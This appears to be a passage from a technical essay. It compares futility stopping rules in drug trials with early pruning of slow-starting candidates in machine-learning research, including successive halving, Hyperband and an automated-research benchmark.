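In 2018 the biostatisticians Korn and Freidlin simulated several futility rules with different delays before the drug takes effect. Some standard rules lost too much power, especially when patients enrolled quickly or the new drug did worse than the standard treatment at first. The drug company Merck has adapted one of their cases as an example for its trial-design software. In it, the trial enrols 680 patients over 12 months and ends after 512 deaths, at about 35 months. The drug does nothing for three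 months and then lowers the death rate by 31 per cent. Interim looks come after half and three quarters of the deaths.

| Futility rule | Stops a trial if the drug is useless | Stops a trial if the drug works | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Stop if the death rate is higher on the new drug | 59.8% | 4.7% | 88.4% |
| Beta-spending | 58.0% | 1.0% | 90.3% |

Beta-spending divides an acceptable risk of wrongly stopping a trial between the looks, with very little allotted to the early ones. Here it stops the trial at the first look only if the death rate is at least 18 per cent higher on the new drug, while at the second look it stops if the two rates are about equal. It leads to a fifth as many wrong decisions as the simpler rule and ends nearly as many useless trials, but later. At the first look, 15 months in, it stops 10 per cent of the useless trials, compared with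 50 per cent for the simpler rule.

Korn and Freidlin's own rule times the first look according to the expected delay. The first look happens only after half of the planned deaths have occurred and two thirds of the deaths so far have come more than three months after the patient joined. In Merck's example, this moves the first look from 15 months to about 20. Korn and Freidlin reported a negligible loss of power in the situations they simulated.

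More recent proposals build the delay into the forecast. In *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025), Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues ask experts before the trial how likely the drug is to work, how large the benefit might be and how long it might take to appear. At the interim look, a program updates these estimates with the patients' data, simulates the rest of the trial many times, and recommends stopping if too few simulations succeed. The designers also simulate different times for the look, because a forecast made too early mostly reflects the experts' assumptions. In an example based on lung cancer, the rule stopped 69 per cent of trials of ineffective drugs and 6 per cent of trials of drugs with a delayed effect. The assumptions differ from Merck's, so the two sets of error rates aren't directly comparable. *A Bayesian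 Optimal Phase II Design for Randomized Immunotherapy Trials* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which stops a trial when the probability that median survival is shorter on the new drug passes a threshold that depends on how many patients have enrolled.

Machine-learning teams could copy the habit of simulating a stopping rule before using it. They could write down plausible learning curves, including a few that start slowly, then run the rule on them and count how many good methods it drops.

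Other parts of the comparison with drug trials fail. Trial designers often know from earlier studies roughly how long an immunotherapy takes to work, but nobody knows how long a newly invented training method will take. A trial usually tests one drug, which has already passed earlier tests, and a futility rule can let every promising trial continue. Successive halving has to eliminate 80 of 81 candidates whatever their merits, so no threshold can hold its errors at 1 or 5 per cent. In Merck's example, the drug also looks slightly better than standard treatment on average by the first interim analysis. A slow starter is still behind at its first check, which is closer to Korn and Freidlin's harder case of a drug that does worse at first.

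Clinical trials and training runs also differ in how much early stopping saves. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) notes that a futility look may save little when a benefit is likely to be delayed, because by then most patients have joined and the trial has incurred most of its costs. In Merck's example, all 680 patients had enrolled three months before the first look. A training run uses compute at every step, so stopping it early always saves some, which makes the case for pruning stronger. However, continuing a training run harms no patients. A team that has saved the model can also resume a stopped run later.

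### Breadth against patience

Giving weak candidates more training, in case they are slow starters, leaves less for untried ones. Hyperband, for example, hedges between trying many candidates and training each for longer. This takes about five times as much training as a single bracket, which uses only one balance between the two. Li and colleagues advise putting most of the budget into one balance if experience suggests that it works.

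Testing many candidates briefly can beat training a few to the end, even when early scores only weakly predict final ones. With 405 units, a team can fully train five random candidates at 81 units each, or train 81 candidates for one unit each and then give the best four a full run from scratch. If early and final scores follow a joint normal distribution, the best of the five random candidates is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. The wider search produces a winner that is on average 2.0 standard deviations better than a typical candidate if the correlation between early and final scores is 0.56, the figure estimated from Wijaya's molecule models. The wider search comes out ahead whenever the correlation is above about 0.07.

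Results from automated research are mostly similar. Auto-Research Arena, by Chen, Ge and colleagues, tested a system called Heuresis, which keeps an archive of diverse programs. With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, Heuresis came sixth of seven systems, and a simple search that builds on one program beat it on eight of the nine objectives. But with GPT-6 Astra, GEAR, which evolves a population of research states, came first and the one-program search came second. Pursuing several lines of research is therefore not always a waste, and how a system divides its experiments among them probably matters more than how many it keeps.

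The normal model doesn't allow for a whole class of methods that starts slowly. Suppose a third of all candidates behave like the slow method in the two-curve example, and the rest like the fast one. After one unit of training, every fast method is ahead of every slow one, so the wide search finishes four fast methods and ends with a loss of 3.111. Five random full runs include at least one slow method 87 per cent of the time, in which case they reach a loss of 3.022. If only one candidate in 81 is slow, however, five random full runs find it only 6 per cent of the time, so choosing full runs at random misses the slow method almost as often as pruning does.

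Trying many candidates briefly is better when new ones are easy to generate, most are bad, and any good one will do. This describes hyperparameter tuning and much of the August study, in which half an hour was enough to find useful methods. Running fewer candidates for longer is better when there are few to try, when early scores misrank a whole class of methods, or when a slow method would do something that no fast one can.

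The third premise is therefore also too strong when applied to hedging. A team can save a slow starter with about a tenth more training if it recognises the method as different in kind and the method takes the lead well before the end of a full run. Assigning agents different research directions helps to supply such methods. With a budget that small, a team can't reliably save a slow starter that looks just like its rivals.

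Sometimes the reason for trying a method implies that its benefit will come late. A remedy for a fault that grows during reinforcement learning can't show a benefit until the fault appears, so a team should base the length of the trial on when it expects the fault, and set that length before seeing any scores. When a team has already tried dozens of variations on a method that usually works within half an hour, the leaderboard is good enough for judging the next one.
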